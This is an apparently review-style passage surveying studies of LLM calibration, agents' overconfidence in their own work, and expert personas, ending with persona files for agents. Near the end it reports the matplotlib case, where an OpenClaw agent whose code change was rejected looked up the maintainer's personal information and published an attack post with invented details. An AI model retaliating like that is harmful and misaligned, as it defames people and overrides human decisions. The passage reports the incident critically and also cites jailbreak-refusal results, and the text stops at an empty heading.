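The Brier score has a different weakness, since it also improves when a model gets more answers right. When all answers have the same confidence $c$ and a fraction $a$ of them are correct, the score equals $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$, and only the first term measures calibration.

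Some studies also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model in the example scores 0.5 in every row because its confidence never varies, so a developer couldn't use that confidence to select only the doubtful answers for a person to check.

### Helpful and unhelpful passages

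Many systems search a document collection and add the best matches to the prompt. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions with three retrieved Wikipedia passages each. Average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and search method. That is very poor calibration, but the paper doesn't report results for the same models without passages, so these figures don't show that retrieval caused it.

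Their controlled test is more informative. Two of the models first received a single passage with the right answer. The researchers then added two passages of one kind:

- Contradictory passages supported a wrong answer.
- Related passages were on the topic but did not answer the question.
- Irrelevant passages had nothing to do with it.

Contradictory passages, which supported two different answers, raised the ECE most, by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. Average confidence stayed about the same as when the evidence supported one answer, so most of the extra error must have come from lower accuracy.

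Adding either related or irrelevant passages alongside the one with the right answer raised the models' average confidence and moderately increased their expected calibration error (ECE). The models also got worse at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones, especially when the added passages were irrelevant. Liu and colleagues suggest that more information of any kind creates false certainty.

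They then trained models on about 2,000 examples to judge the passages before answering, which improved the ECE by 10.9% on the kind of question used in training and by 8.0% on other kinds. Under one of their rules, a model should fall back on what it learned in training when any of the passages contradict each other. But in their test one of the conflicting passages was correct, and a model that followed the rule would ignore that passage along with the others.

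One helpful passage may be enough to offset many unhelpful ones, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* They measured confidence in several ways. One was to ask the model for a number. Another was to have it answer 16 times and count how many answers agreed with the most common one. The table gives Brier scores for a Llama model on English questions and a Qwen model on Chinese ones:

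| Passages in the prompt | Agreement, English | Agreement, Chinese | Stated confidence, English | Stated confidence, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 | 0.445 | 0.477 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.139 | 0.441 |
| 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.208 | 0.119 |
| 5 helpful, 5 unhelpful | 0.010 | 0.150 | 0.023 | 0.242 |
| 1 helpful, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.124 |

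The agreement scores support the claim. One helpful passage sharply improved them in both languages, and adding ten unhelpful passages did not undo the gain. The results for stated confidence are less consistent. In English, the score was better with ten unhelpful passages than with one helpful passage among ten. With another way of asking for confidence, the Chinese score worsened from 0.165 to 0.412 when a helpful passage replaced an unhelpful one.

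Much of the improvement also comes from accuracy. When the Qwen model answered, it was right 41.1% of the time without passages, 16.8% with ten unhelpful ones and 86.3% with one helpful passage among ten. At 86.3% accuracy, even a model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.14.

These scores leave out refusals, which can also express a model's doubt. Qwen refused 2.7% of the questions when given no passages, 36.3% when given ten unhelpful passages and none when given a helpful one. With only unhelpful passages, it refused more than a third of the questions it knew well enough to answer. Unhelpful passages therefore made Qwen more cautious about answering, but it was overconfident when it did answer.

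### Search results and code execution

An agent collects much of its added text itself, by using tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues found that web search and code execution had opposite effects on how confident an agent was when it was wrong. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with no tool, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after training it to use the tool. Search was tested on factual questions and code on mathematics. To keep the comparison fair, the confidence figures cover only questions that the model got wrong in all three settings:

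| Test | Tool | Confidence when wrong: no tool → prompted → trained | Accuracy: no tool → prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 → 0.901 → 0.948 | 15.5% → 34.3% → 43.1% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 → 0.911 → 0.967 | 18.7% → 22.4% → 27.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 → 0.915 → 0.868 | 12.2% → 4.4% → 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 → 0.904 → 0.879 | 15.7% → 5.8% → 19.8% |
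| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 → 0.913 → 0.890 | 63.4% → 48.6% → 77.0% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the split to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often crashes or returns an error message, so at least some mistakes are visible, although a program can run and still give a wrong answer. A web search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, and the pages can look like evidence because they tend to share words with the question. The researchers also think that an agent treats the search itself as due diligence and becomes more certain as a result.

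This explanation is plausible, but the experiment never used the two tools on the same questions, so subject matter could explain part of the difference. The effect of code is also modest, since the trained model was still at least 87% confident in its wrong answers.

Overconfidence also depends on accuracy, which search nearly tripled on Natural Questions. If the model without search was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by roughly 0.88 − 0.16 = 0.72. The trained search agent had an ECE of 0.528, so its calibration was probably better overall, even though it was more confident in its wrong answers. On HotpotQA, where accuracy rose less, the same estimate gives a gap of 0.67 without search, compared with a measured ECE of 0.699 with it.

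Code had the reverse problem when the model was only prompted to use it. On MATH-500, confidence in wrong answers fell by about 6 points, but accuracy fell by about 15 points, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy probably widened.

The researchers reduced the search agent's overconfidence by rewarding calibration in training. On Natural Questions, this lowered the ECE from 0.528 to 0.303 without a loss of accuracy. A version that weighted calibration more heavily reached an ECE of 0.091, but its accuracy fell to 22.3%, so an agent with a lower ECE can be much less useful.

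### Agents' forecasts of their own scores

More information can also improve calibration, as Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. Their agents had to find and run published specialist models, such as one that predicts how RNA molecules fold. Besides the task, an agent received one of four levels of information:

1. nothing more
2. the name of the specialist model for the task
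3. the name, and how to load and call the model
4. all of this, and a protocol with a full recipe for the task

In half of the conditions, the agent also had to state the score it expected. The researchers subtracted the actual score $S$ from this forecast $\hat{S}$ and divided by the distance between the specialist's published-method score $R$ and the score $B$ that the language model gets on its own:

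$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{\hat{S}-S}{|R-B|}$$

A positive error means the agent overestimated its score. In the RNA task, $R$ is 0.735 and $B$ is 0, so an agent that expected 0.70 and scored 0.40 would have an error of about 0.41.

Agents built on three Qwen3.5 models were overconfident on average, the smallest model most of all. More information reduced the error in their confidence. The protocol helped most, sharply cutting both the average error and its spread, and it also raised scores and lowered cost.

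This does not contradict the results on retrieved passages, because the added text was very different. The protocol was entirely correct and written for the task, so agents had no noise to filter out or conflicts to resolve. In terms of the earlier formula, the protocol raised accuracy enough to outweigh any rise in confidence.

Another difference is that these agents forecast a score on a whole set of examples, while a model answering a trivia question judges whether one answer is right. A good procedure can make the score on a whole set nearly constant, and an agent then doesn't need much insight into its own abilities to forecast it. In one task, agents estimated the redshift of galaxies, a measure of how far their light has been stretched. Without the protocol, between 66% and 92% of finished runs failed to clearly beat a trivial guess, depending on the information and time the agents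 had. With it, none failed, and the average score was 0.753 at every time limit, the same as the specialist's.

The calibration results also leave out the one main task where following the specialist was a mistake. On multiple-choice astronomy questions, the language models scored 96.7% on average by themselves, but agents used a weaker specialist model in 99.8% of runs and scored 68.5%. Wiedmann and colleagues did not show how a detailed protocol affects confidence when it leads an agent to a worse method.

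Telling the agents to check their work had little effect. Even when they were instructed not to submit without convincing evidence, they checked only the format of the answer in about three-quarters of runs. A tool that scored the current answer against the correct one sharply reduced the calibration error. This fits Xuan and colleagues' explanation that feedback about errors limits overconfidence. Real projects rarely have such a tool, but a test suite can provide some of the same feedback.

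### When an agent sees its own work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing finished work, another kind of added information, helps an agent judge whether the work has succeeded. On 100 difficult programming tasks, one agent wrote the code and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance that it would pass. The second agent made its estimate before the work began, during it or after seeing the finished change.

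After seeing the change, agents were far too optimistic:

| Model | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Seeing the finished code change did not help the models tell successes from failures. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for forecasts made before any code existed (0.62 versus 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.64 versus 0.55 for Claude), but none of the differences is statistically significant. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecast before the work was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name the browser engine used for the setting. The forecast rose to 82% after the model saw plausible code, but the code failed.

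Confidence usually fell partway through the work, even as the model gained information. Claude's average forecast of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But forecasts fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a drop was of little use as a warning of failure.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested as agents in physical or simulated surroundings judged the outcome more accurately after acting than before. Their confidence also rose, and the ECE of their final judgements was still between 9.2% and 35.4%. Seeing the result may have helped here but not in the coding study because these agents could observe the effects of their actions, while the reviewers in the coding study could read the code but not run it.

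A forecast for a whole run is also different from confidence in a single step. An agent that is 95% confident in each of 20 steps, and right that often, is well calibrated at each step. If its errors are independent, only about 36% of its runs will be free of errors, but if the errors all fall in the same few runs, up to 95% will be. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that errors within real runs are linked. It also found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over a whole run could hide overconfidence that appeared near the end.

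A low confidence score can have two causes. An agent buying a shirt may be unsure which product fits the request, or the user may not have given a size. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompted agents to estimate the two separately. On household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, this improved a combined measure of when agents asked for clarification by 73% compared with asking for a single number. Better decisions about when to ask do not necessarily mean that the agents' confidence was more accurate.

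### Forecasting questions

Questions about future events are a good test of confidence, because the answer cannot be in the training data. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether better instructions improve forecasts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They compared 37 additions to a short prompt, using four models from 2024 and 100 yes-or-no questions.

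Most additions made no measurable difference. In the main analysis, only two had a significant effect, and both made forecasts worse. One told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from an initial probability and updating it with evidence. It raised the Brier score by 0.030, from an average of a little over 0.2. Like the model with the misleading note, the models became more decisive as well as less accurate. Their forecasts were on average 19.9 points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 points for the short prompt.

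Forecasts sometimes became more decisive without getting worse. When asked to reason step by step, the model gave forecasts 17.2 points away from 50%, and the Brier score improved slightly, if at all. Asking for the historical frequency of similar events also seemed to help a little, but the gain was significant only in a simpler analysis.

Telling the models to "be cautious of overconfidence" did not change how far their forecasts were from 50% or how accurate they were. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising instructions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt reliably improved forecasts, and one written by experienced human forecasters made them worse. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) similarly found that, for questions about medical images, no prompting strategy consistently improved the calibration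 of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although asking for several candidate answers did better than most.

Added facts had larger effects, in both directions. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave GPT-5 and three other models up to ten news excerpts published before each question was written. The four models' average accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance questions and from 52% to 59% on sports. It fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology. Each category had only 25 questions, so some of these changes could be noise.

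News that looks relevant can mislead a model. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered no with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines that described such tariffs as likely, it answered yes with a confidence of 0.65. Another question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The search returned news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its correct answer to a wrong one. Its stated confidence fell in both cases.

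The study's calibration figures are harder to trust. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had always favoured its own answers, the score would have been at most 0.34. The prompt asked for confidence in the answer, but the Brier formula uses the probability of "yes", so some confident "no" answers may have been scored as confident "yes" answers.

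### Instructions that ask for doubt

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate did lower overconfidence in Kaddour and colleagues' study of coding agents. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task where the change failed, an ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible-looking addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%.

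This instruction worked better than the forecasting prompt, perhaps because it was to find faults, which is an action, while the forecasting prompt was only a warning against an attitude. The models and tasks also differed, however. The instruction more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

GPT-5.2-Codex improved only because its estimates fell overall, by 12 points for failed changes and 11 for successful ones, so it was no better at telling them apart. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates brought the ECE down to 0.01 without a new prompt. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for failures and 8 for successes, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. Those differences suggest that the search for bugs produced useful evidence, but they could be due to chance.

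Confidence also depends on who appears to have written an answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own message or as the user's. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, the models were on average 18 points more confident in answers presented as their own. Their confidence was better calibrated when the answers were presented as the user's. A harness could therefore put an agent's answer in a user message before asking how likely the answer is to be right.

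### Skills and instruction files

The study by Wiedmann and colleagues is the closest existing test of a skill. Its protocol, a written procedure for one task, improved agents' forecasts. But the protocol was correct and complete, and agents received it directly in the prompt. A typical skill covers a whole class of tasks, and the agent may load the wrong skill or none at all.

Instruction files are further from anything researchers have tested. They contain many lines that are irrelevant to the current task, so they resemble the irrelevant passages that raised confidence in small models. It is unknown whether current coding agents react the same way.

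A direct test would be simple to add to existing experiments. The agent would estimate the chance that its code passes the hidden tests before they run, once with the file and once without. The developer-written files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested raised success by 2.4 points on average. If they raised stated confidence by more than that, they would have made the agents more overconfident while slightly improving their work.

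## Whether an expert persona makes answers more accurate

Telling a model it is an expert usually does little to improve its accuracy on questions with a known answer, and sometimes lowers it. Open-ended answers change more. They tend to go deeper into the subject, but they can also be harder to read and break more of the user's explicit instructions.

### Why a role might help

An expert persona adds no facts, so it can help only if the model has learned something useful that its answers would otherwise leave out. This is plausible because models learn from text by physicians, students and people guessing on forums, and an opening like "You are a cardiologist" could make the model more likely to answer as a physician would.

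A role can also imply a way of working. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a user who asks for feedback "like a professor" wants a professor's criteria and reasoning as well as the tone. In one example, a user asks for a framework and Python code for predicting sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. When the request included "as a data scientist", it proposed a way to deal with the small number of sepsis cases in the data and warned that giving a lot of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. A data scientist wouldn't necessarily know this, so the role seems to have made the answer more thorough in general.

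One objection is that a good model should give a thorough answer even without an expert persona. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) takes this view and requires only that an expert persona not make answers worse.

### Early results

Users began to share "act as a..." prompts soon after ChatGPT's release, and several early papers reported that roles improved reasoning. Many of those papers are weak evidence. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. The roles ranged from medical specialists to a coin, which one paper used for questions about coin flips. Fifteen of the papers tested only OpenAI models, often without giving the exact version, and some never ran the same task without a persona.

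Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, ran a larger test with a proper control. They tried 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. The current version of the study uses open models from four families. None of the roles did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Matching the role to the subject helped only slightly. Prompts that described the audience ("You are talking to a lawyer") did slightly better than prompts that gave the model the role. This is evidence against the idea that the model must take on an expert's identity to use an expert's knowledge.

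Choosing the best role separately for each question raised accuracy a lot, but this is weak evidence that roles help, because a model that guesses will almost always be right at least once in 162 attempts at a four-option question. A useful test requires picking the right role in advance. Zheng and colleagues tried several automatic methods for doing this, and they often did no better than picking a role at random.

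Any change of wording can alter a model's answers, so a difference between two personas may come from their wording alone. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) controls for this with paraphrases of "helpful assistant", such as "fruitful facilitator". These all describe the same character, so differences among them show the effect of wording. A role has a real effect only if it changes the results by more than that.

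### Expertise, names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues set out what a persona ought to do and then tested whether it does. They used nine open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. If $M(p,T)$ is the model's score on task $T$ with persona $p$, and $\varnothing$ means no persona, the effect of a persona is

$$\text{Adv}(p,T) = M(p,T) - M(\varnothing,T)$$

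They test three requirements:

- **Advantage.** For an expert in the task's subject, Adv should be zero or more.
- **Robustness.** Irrelevant details should make no difference. The researchers gave the model one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours and recorded the worst result, $\min_p \text{Adv}(p,T)$, which should be zero.
- **Fidelity.** A persona with more education or closer expertise should score higher. The measure is a rank correlation between the expected order of the personas and the order of their scores.

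Expert roles mostly met the first requirement. Depending on the model and the type of expert, they helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B benefited most, improving on 37% of tasks when given a fairly specific expert role for each question. But very narrow roles lowered Gemma-2-27B's scores on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved. Across models, expert roles tended to help or make no difference in history, and to hurt or make no difference in physics and engineering.

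Some of the gains may come from hints in the role. Another model wrote the specific roles after reading each question, and a role such as "expert in modular arithmetic" also names the method to use. One set of questions tests whether a model will answer from a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. A sample role for these questions describes an expert in applying information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". That is an instruction about which source to believe, and it would probably work as well without the expert persona.

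The models did worse on robustness. A name or favourite colour lowered the score by almost 30 points in the worst case, and the worst name or colour made a statistically significant difference in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. But taking the worst of several results exaggerates the problem. If names and colours had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the worst of six colours would still look significantly harmful in about 14% of tasks, and the worst of twelve names in about 26%. Chance could therefore explain the 14% figure but not the 59%. Larger models were no more robust. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only models with 70 billion parameters or more, and generally made smaller ones worse.

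Accuracy rose only slightly with the persona's expertise. On average, each step up in education raised it by 0.7 points, each step in specialisation by 0.8, and each step closer to the question's subject by 0.2. An expert in the wrong field therefore did nearly as well as one in the right field, which suggests that the persona does little to help the model retrieve knowledge specific to that field.

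### Losses on multiple-choice questions

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found more harm to accuracy. They tested six small open models with expert personas of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. In their main example, apparently Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest.

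In one case, a mathematician persona led Mistral-7B to get a simple problem wrong. The model was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes gives less than 3 and answered 35/36. With the persona, it counted nine such outcomes.

Hu and colleagues think a persona's effect on an ability depends on when the model learned that ability. Factual recall comes mostly from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to continue text. Tone, format and the refusal of harmful requests come from later training to follow instructions. Because a persona is itself an instruction, they think it strengthens the abilities learned in later training and interferes with factual recall.

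The results on refusals fit this explanation. JailbreakBench is a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, and a long "safety monitor" persona raised the share of these attacks that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. Two models had lost their safety training when their makers retrained them to reason, and they refused almost nothing with or without a persona. But refusal rates on harmful requests don't measure whether the persona also made a model refuse harmless ones.

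The claimed gains in writing and in extracting information from text are less secure. They come from MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores answers from 1 to 10 and each category has only ten questions. The study's full results cover five models and show the following changes when each category gets its matching persona:

| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, matching persona | MMLU, average of all 12 personas | Writing | Extraction |
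|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% | −0.60 | −2.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% | −0.15 | +1.65 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% | −0.25 | −0.81 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% | −1.35 | −0.10 |

Writing improved in one of five models and extraction in two. The explanation also changes to fit the data. The researchers list reasoning among abilities that come from pretraining, but when personas improved the reasoning score, they attribute the gain to better formatting.

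The losses on MMLU are consistent, but they may not be losses of expert knowledge. For two of the exam's four subject areas, the "expert" persona described a helpful assistant. With that persona, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% in the social sciences but lost only about six points in the other of these two areas. A model with no knowledge of the subject could still score about 25% by guessing, so the persona text probably disrupted how the model chose an answer letter.

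Hu and colleagues also built a system, PRISM, that applies personas selectively. A model writes questions and answers each one with and without a persona. It then compares the two answers twice, swapping their order. An add-on to the model learns to imitate the persona answers that won both comparisons, and a small switch learns which questions to leave to the original model. On Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM raised the overall score from 71.8 to 73.5, while using the matching persona every time gave 72.2. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, because the switch sent most of those questions to the original model.

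### Advice, explanations and other open-ended work

Most people who ask for an expert's view are not setting a multiple-choice exam. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles. It answered each with no role, with a one-line expert role, and with longer role descriptions that software selected to suit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which condition they came from:

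| Quality | No role | One-line expert | Selected role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Overall average | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The average score hardly changes because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly cancel out, though the balance depends on the question. Selected roles scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs (4.40 against 4.38), and lower on requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation (4.32 against 4.44). Answers with selected roles were also longer, with more caveats and technical terms. AI judges can wrongly rate such features as expertise, so the gain in depth may be smaller than it looks. The accuracy scores are also a judge's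 ratings, since the questions had no answer key.

Ji and colleagues studied tasks from real conversations, which makes their results more relevant to ordinary use. They collected requests in which a user had assigned a role, then made a second version of each without it. To both versions they added the same requirements that a program can check, such as an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. Eight models worked on both versions, with a simulated user asking follow-up questions. An AI judge scored depth from 1 to 5 against a checklist written from the version without the role. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the model met every checkable requirement:

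| Model | Depth, no role → role | Requirements met, no role → role |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.56 → 3.55 | 76.9% → 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99 → 2.04 | 89.0% → 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 74.9% → 58.0% |

Adding a role lowered the share of prompts on which models met the requirements from between 75% and 89% to between 52% and 60% across all eight models. This is a large loss in instruction-following for such a small change, and longer answers do not explain it. Models mostly missed requirements about the content of the answer, and compliance with layout requirements fell less. Because such different models ended up with similar scores, the cause may be a particular set of requirements that clashes with the roles, and a different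 set might show a smaller loss.

Roles also led models to add specifics that nothing in the conversation supported. Ji and colleagues read 321 such cases from the largest Qwen model, about 7% of its answers with a role. A third involved statistics, and a quarter involved named people, organisations or other entities. The overall effect was small, at most 0.12 points on the five-point scale, and it disappeared when the researchers compared answers of similar length. Longer answers have more room for unsupported details. The researchers did not look these details up, so some may be true.

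The study doesn't settle whether roles make open-ended answers more correct. The main judge rated factual correctness higher with a role for most models, but the direction of the effect changed when judges from other companies scored a sample of the answers. Every judge rated depth higher with a role.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study scores answers. Multiple-choice scores don't reflect the depth that personas add or any loss of clarity. AI judges often give higher scores for a change of form. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a user asked for an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a report. The judge gave 7 out of 10 to the version written without a persona and 9 to the version written with a writer persona, which had a subject line and asked for comments on three specific points.

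Scoring methods differ even among multiple-choice tests, which probably explains part of the difference in results. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the letters A to D. The model wrote no reasoning for an expert persona to improve, but the persona's extra text could still do harm. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had the models write out a response, extracted the answer from it, and found mostly neutral or positive effects. No study has compared the two scoring methods with the same personas.

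Longer personas have larger effects. In the study by Hu and colleagues, long personas reduced accuracy on MMLU more than short ones did, but they also raised refusals on JailbreakBench by 17.7 points, compared with 8.9 for short ones. Zheng and colleagues used only a few words per role, which may be why they found so little effect. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU questions, and none of the 162 roles had a significant effect, so the model alone cannot explain the difference between the two studies.

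The gain from an expert persona varies between models, but it doesn't simply depend on how strong the model is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained almost nothing, but neither did Llama-3.3-70B, an older model with much lower scores for depth. The largest Qwen3.5 model gained about as much as the smallest. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026 or tests personas on agents that edit files or run commands.

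### Personas and confidence

A role can change how sure a model sounds without changing how often it is right. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on science questions from high-school to PhD level. The models reported higher confidence when answering as an "expert" and lower confidence as a "layman", while their accuracy stayed about the same. Their reported confidence also varied with demographic details in stereotyped ways. For example, it was lower when they answered as a woman than as other genders, and higher when they answered as a middle-aged person than as someone of another age.

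An expert persona is therefore a poor choice for an overconfident model, and a layman persona could improve its calibration. A more direct remedy is to have the model estimate how many of ten questions it could answer, without answering them, and to collect its answers separately. When Xu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on PhD-level chemistry, the expected calibration error fell from 0.485 to 0.161.

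Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, tested personality traits instead of expertise. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rated how relevant a passage was to a search query and then reported their confidence in the rating. The prompts described a person who was high or low in one of five standard traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers scored the confidence reports with three measures:

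$$R_O = 1 - \bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad R_U = \bar{c}_{\text{right}}, \qquad \text{HMR} = \frac{2R_O R_U}{R_O + R_U}$$

Here $\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average confidence in wrong ratings and $\bar{c}_{\text{right}}$ the average confidence in right ones. Higher is better on all three.

The low-conscientiousness persona worked best. Its prompt described someone relaxed who dislikes schedules and admits to procrastinating, and it improved both $R_O$ and the combined HMR score in all 24 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. High neuroticism, a persona full of worry and self-doubt, also reduced overconfidence in every model except DeepSeek-V3. But both personas lowered confidence in correct ratings too. High conscientiousness, by contrast, made several models more confident when they were right but did little to lower their confidence when they were wrong.

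HMR can rise without a model getting better at recognising its mistakes. Suppose a model reports the same confidence $c$ for every rating. Then $R_O = 1 - c$ and $R_U = c$, so HMR is $2c(1-c)$. If a persona lowers that confidence from 90% to 70%, HMR rises from 0.18 to 0.42, but the reports still don't help identify the wrong ratings. Some of the benefit of a careless or anxious persona could be a general drop in confidence, like the one in GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates when it was told to look for bugs.

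The persona that improved confidence, low conscientiousness, generally agreed poorly with human raters. Low agreeableness, a blunt and sceptical persona, beat the default for every model and dataset on Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For DeepSeek-V3 on one dataset, kappa rose from 0.275 to 0.308. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models too generous, and that a disagreeable persona offsets this by making them stricter about calling a passage relevant. If so, the persona corrects one bias in one kind of task, and it might worsen the ratings of a model that was already too strict.

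## How persona files change what agents do

Giving a model an expert role does little for its accuracy, but a persona can change how an agent acts. Persona files strongly affect how agents write. Their effect on what agents do is less predictable and depends on the model, the agent's accumulated memory, and whether the persona describes something the agent can do.

### What a persona file contains

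OpenClaw is free software for running a long-lived agent on one's own computer. It adds the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, to the system prompt. The default version, in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Its instructions include having opinions, looking things up before asking questions, and not being "a corporate drone" or "a sycophant."

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* advises users to reserve SOUL.md for "voice, stance, and style" and put operating rules in AGENTS.md. But the default SOUL.md also includes a rule about conduct, "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for". A user who rewrites the file to make its tone livelier could delete that safeguard without noticing, much as a custom output style can remove Claude Code's instruction to run tests.

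The agent may also be able to rewrite the file. The template ends with "This file is yours to evolve" and includes a request that the agent tell the user about any changes. After a few weeks, the file may therefore contain text from OpenClaw, the user and the agent.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The change was a minor speed improvement for an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). The project requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer maintainer who handled the request, closed it and describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

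The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information and published a blog post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent blamed the refusal on insecurity and prejudice and presented invented details as fact. It linked to the attack in the discussion of its code. A second post listed lessons such as "Fight back". The agent later apologised, but it kept submitting code to other projects.

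The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and apologised to Shambaugh, but did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack.

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, whose opening lines include "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The file also instructs the agent to have strong opinions, champion free speech and, under the heading "Don't stand down," push back against anyone who tries to intimidate it. The only limits are not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private material, followed by "Everything else is fair game."

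*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints OpenClaw's default file from spring 2026. That file includes instructions to be careful with anything public and, when in doubt, to "ask before acting externally". Rathbun's file has neither instruction, although the default may have been different in February.

### Why the case does not settle the cause

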